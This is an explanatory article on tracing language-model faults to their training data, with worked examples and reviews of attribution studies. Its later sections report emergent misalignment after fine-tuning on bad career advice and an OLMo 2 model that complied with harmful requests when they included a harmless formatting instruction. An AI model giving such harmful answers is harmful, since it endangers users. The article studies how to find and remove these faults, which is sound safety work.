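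Suppose she finds it in four. To explain the deployed model, she computes run-specific scores with MAGIC, which takes as much computation as three to five fine-tunings. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that MAGIC has an advantage when there is only one question to explain. For a single CIFAR-10 test image, it took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and they describe TRAK and EK-FAC as 20 to 100 times slower. MAGIC loses this advantage when there are many questions.

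The FAQ ranks far above every other text. When she sets its weight to 0 and replays the run, the share of wrong answers drops from 70 to 20 per cent.

This result needs a control. If training is so sensitive that any small change sends it to a different solution, removing any text has the same effect as changing the seed. The fault appears in about 40 per cent of runs with new seeds, so a replay without a harmless page would lose the fault about 60 per cent of the time. This worry is realistic, because in Speck and Shepard's experiment replacing one row of text changed the models by a similar amount whatever the new row contained. The engineer therefore replays the run five more times, each time removing a different, randomly chosen refund page instead of the FAQ. If the fault stays in all five, she has good reason to think that the FAQ's content matters. If it vanishes in most of them, the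 FAQ still has a large run-specific effect, but so do many other pages, so naming the FAQ as the cause would explain very little.

Suppose the fault stays. She then trains ten models without the FAQ, using fresh seeds, and four are still faulty. The FAQ explains the deployed model, but deleting it does not protect the next one from the fault. It still gives her a lead, so she searches the data for other texts with a ninety-day limit, finds the remaining nine, deletes all ten and trains ten more models, none of which is faulty.

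If the fault still occurred in 40 per cent of runs, she would see ten clean runs only 0.6 per cent of the time. But 40 per cent was a rough estimate, and a rarer fault takes more runs to rule out. At a frequency of 12 per cent, she would see ten clean runs 28 per cent of the time. She can learn more from the same models by comparing the average share of wrong answers before and after the deletion, because a count of faulty models is the same whether a model gets 51 or 95 per cent of its answers wrong.

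The whole diagnosis costs about as much as 40 fine-tunings. Its two kinds of retraining can come out in four ways:

| Replay of the original run without the suspects | Fresh runs without the suspects | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fault gone | Fault rarer | Report them as the cause and delete them |
| Fault gone | Fault as common as before | Report them as the cause, and look for a larger group before the next training |
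| Fault remains | Fault rarer | Delete them, but keep looking for the cause of this incident |
| Fault remains | Fault as common as before | Look elsewhere, or test them together with similar texts that could take their place |

### What to save before training

The engineer can only replay a run if someone kept the necessary records. Lee and colleagues had to do this when their 152-million-parameter model hit a time limit at step 88,788 of 91,553. They resumed it deterministically from the stored weights, the optimiser's state, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. The remaining training took 0.7 hours, but preparing the dataset again took 2.35 hours, so it is worth keeping the prepared data too. A fuller set of records would include:

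- the processed training texts, with an identifier for each and a hash, a short fingerprint that exposes any later change to the file
- the identifiers of the examples in every batch, because a newer version of a library may shuffle differently from the same seed
- the initial weights, all seeds, and the state of every random number generator at each checkpoint
- the optimiser's state at each checkpoint, along with the weights
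- the code, settings, library versions and type of hardware
- in reinforcement learning, every answer the model generated and the reward it received

Saving the order of 400,000 examples at eight bytes each takes about 3 megabytes. A checkpoint of a model with seven billion parameters takes 84 gigabytes if it stores each weight and Adam's two running averages at four bytes per number. The data order is therefore always worth saving, while the number of checkpoints depends on the budget. The engineer should also test the replay before she needs it, by running the first hundred steps twice and comparing the weights.

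Records of individual examples are also useful after training. Ai2, the research institute that develops the open OLMo models, describes how the interpretability company Goodfire traced part of a rise in harmful answers to particular examples in the preference data. Goodfire could do this because Ai2 publishes every preferred and rejected response.

### When retraining costs too much

If a model costs millions to train, the engineer can't afford forty runs, but some of her other options need no attribution. She can search the data for "ninety days" and delete the outdated pages because they are wrong, whatever their effect on this model. She can also give the assistant a fixed answer to refund questions, which protects customers while she investigates.

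If the model was trained in several stages, repeating only the last one may be feasible. The developer should first test the model from before that stage, because a fault that was already present has to be explained by earlier data.

Saved checkpoints can narrow the search within a stage. Sampling answers from each one takes little compute compared with training and shows when the fault appeared. If it appeared between two neighbouring checkpoints, she can replay that stretch and compute run-specific scores for it. MAGIC was accurate over 100 steps in several of Lee and colleagues' tests, but not over 400, so she may need to split a longer stretch. To learn whether an effect lasted, she has to continue the replay to the end of training without the suspected examples. For a fault that appeared in the last tenth of the run, this takes a tenth of the compute of a full training run.

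Small models can help a developer choose between large collections of text for the next training run. Khaddaj and colleagues' results support this use, but they don't show that a small model can identify the single page behind a large model's mistake.

If she can't replay anything, she can still rank the pages by the finished model's sensitivity and use the ranking to decide what to read first.

### Tracing an attention head to its training data

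So far the behaviour measure has been something the model outputs. An engineer may also want to know which training data gave rise to an internal component, particularly if she suspects that the component produces the fault. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, investigated this for two kinds of attention head. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that select which earlier words to use when predicting the next one. A previous-token head attends to the word just before the current one. An induction head continues repeated sequences, so if "A B" appeared earlier and the text has now reached "A" again, it makes "B" more likely.

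They used the four smallest models of the open Pythia family, which have 14 to 160 million parameters. The procedure for an induction head has three steps:

1. Follow the head's score through training and find the stretch in which it rises sharply. For the smallest model, this was steps 1,000 to 1,999.
2. Build random sequences that repeat themselves, and measure how much the head's output directly raises the correct next word.
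3. Use this as the behaviour measure in an influence function, with gradients and curvature computed only for the head's own weights. Rank every text from that stretch of training.

For the smallest model, ranking 1,024,000 texts took 11.6 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Many of the top-ranked texts were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX code and strings of meaningless characters.

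Chen and colleagues then retrained the models without the top-ranked texts, at most 10 per cent of the total, by setting those texts' gradients to zero. The heads formed later or more weakly, while deleting the same number of random texts had almost no effect. When they instead retrained the models with extra copies of the top-ranked texts, the heads formed earlier than with extra copies of random texts.

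The retraining kept Pythia's original data order and seeds, so these tests address the run-specific question for groups of texts. The deletion test is cleaner than the insertion test because every other text keeps its place. Inserting 100,000 copies into training with 1,024 texts per step adds about 98 steps' worth of data and probably delays all later texts. The comparison with random copies corrects for this delay, but a comparison with the unchanged run would not.

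Chen and colleagues also found that the top texts overlapped strongly between random seeds. They describe this as a check against incidental randomness in the pipeline, but don't say whether the seeds affected model training or only the score calculation. The overlap would be evidence about the averaged effect only if the seeds affected training.

There is better evidence that the type of text matters across runs. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract patterns from the top 2,000 texts of the smallest model and generate new texts from them. Adding these to training raised the induction score in models of all four sizes, by 10 to 16 per cent at the end of the measured stretch. In the 160-million-parameter model, the score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, compared with 0.521 when the patterns came from that model's own top texts. The smallest model's patterns carried over to models of other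 sizes, so they don't depend on its initial weights.

The word "caused" could mislead an engineer tracing a fault here, because the texts mainly changed when the heads formed. The scores eventually reached similar levels with or without the deletions. The induction score kept rising even when Chen and colleagues blocked 95 per cent of the texts in part of the critical stretch. They conclude that the formation of these heads is a collective property of the data. Deleting the top-ranked texts to remove an unwanted component might therefore only delay it.

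The component's function can also move to other heads. In the 14-million-parameter model, the interventions changed the heads' induction scores by at most about 0.1, and the heads kept their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while those of other heads rose. An engineer who watched only that head would think she had removed the mechanism. The problem is worse for the effect averaged over retraining, because the fourth head in a given layer may do something different in a run with other initial weights. She should define the component by what it does, for example as the strongest induction head anywhere in the model, and also measure the faulty behaviour.

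Chen and colleagues measured a related behaviour, how well the model uses earlier text, by comparing its loss late in a long text with its loss at the beginning. This ability weakened and strengthened together with the induction heads, which they take as causal evidence that the heads support it. That is plausible, but repetitive text could also teach a model to use earlier words in ways that don't involve these heads. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible.

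### Faults that researchers traced to fine-tuning data

Few published studies test a fix on several seeds. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did so for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then collected ten answers to each of 44 test questions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 9, and they counted answers rated below 3 as misaligned.

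They scored each training example by comparing its gradient at the end of fine-tuning with a gradient that separated misaligned from aligned answers, with and without a correction for curvature. They removed a fifth of the examples and retrained with 12 seeds per condition, combining four sets of initial values for the newly trained weights with three data orders. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a model that detects harmful text.

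| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The runs used new seeds, so this tests averaged effects, but only over fine-tuning, because every run started from the same pretrained model. It shows that scores from finished weights can predict how removing about 1,200 examples changes later models on average, but it gives little evidence about the effect of any single example.

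Deleting the most influential fifth of the examples is a poor repair, because the model still gives misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time without them. The examples can replace one another. Training on a random 5 per cent of the data, fewer than 300 examples, produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it. An engineer with this fault should drop the whole dataset or replace its answers with good advice. Paulo and colleagues note from earlier work that benign versions of such datasets don't cause comparable misalignment.

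When the comparison was repeated on Qwen and Llama models, scores worked best on the model that had produced them. Scores from other models still helped, but less.

*Concept Influence* (2026) reports larger improvements on Qwen2.5-7B, where removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered a score for "evil" answers. But its training sets mixed good and bad examples, so a method can succeed just by telling the two apart. That makes the task easier than in Paulo and colleagues' main experiment, where all the advice was bad.

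A fault that nobody planted is a more realistic test. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found one in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused plain harmful requests, but complied about 7 per cent of the time when the request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Before the last stage of training, the model almost never complied. That stage used 378,341 pairs of answers to teach the model to prefer one answer over the other. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

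Xiao and Aranguri located such pairs by comparing the network's internal activations rather than gradients. For each pair, they subtracted the average activations on the rejected answer from those on the preferred one. They did the same for the fault, subtracting the activations on a refusal from those on a compliant answer. All activations came from the model before preference training. Pairs whose difference pointed in the same direction as the fault's ranked highest. Ranking all the pairs took 12 hours on an H100 graphics processor and cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method LESS and $500 for a language model that read every pair.

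They then repeated the preference training after either removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs or swapping the preferred and rejected answers in them. Removing the pairs lowered the rate of harmful answers to 2.9 per cent, and swapping the answers lowered it to 1.7 per cent. Both results were better than those of the other two methods.

The description mentions one retraining per condition. The confidence intervals come from resampling the 120 test prompts, so they don't account for the choice of seed. The improvement is still unlikely to be pure luck. Swapping the answers is a stronger change than removing the pairs, and it had a stronger effect. The pairs also reward the same behaviour that the retraining reduced. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire's own account of the work, reports that the fault was even more pronounced in OLMo 2 32B. A model of that size can't share the smaller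 one's initial weights, so the fault is probably not peculiar to one run. The comparison between attribution methods is less secure, since a difference of a point or two could easily come from the seed.

An Alignment Forum post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reports the opposite result for broader behaviours. Removing the top-scored examples from an OLMo model's fine-tuning data often did worse than removing examples at random. The scoring methods included a language model that read each example and variants of Goodfire's activation method.

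The two results are compatible if the kind of fault matters. Xiao and Aranguri's model had learned a narrow behaviour, which a recognisable group of mislabelled pairs rewarded. A broad behaviour may come from thousands of ordinary examples that each contribute a little, so deleting the top-ranked ones leaves many others that teach it. The engineer's ten outdated refund pages resemble the mislabelled pairs, so deleting them has a good chance of working. If her complaint were that the assistant is too eager to please, she should expect deletion to help much less.
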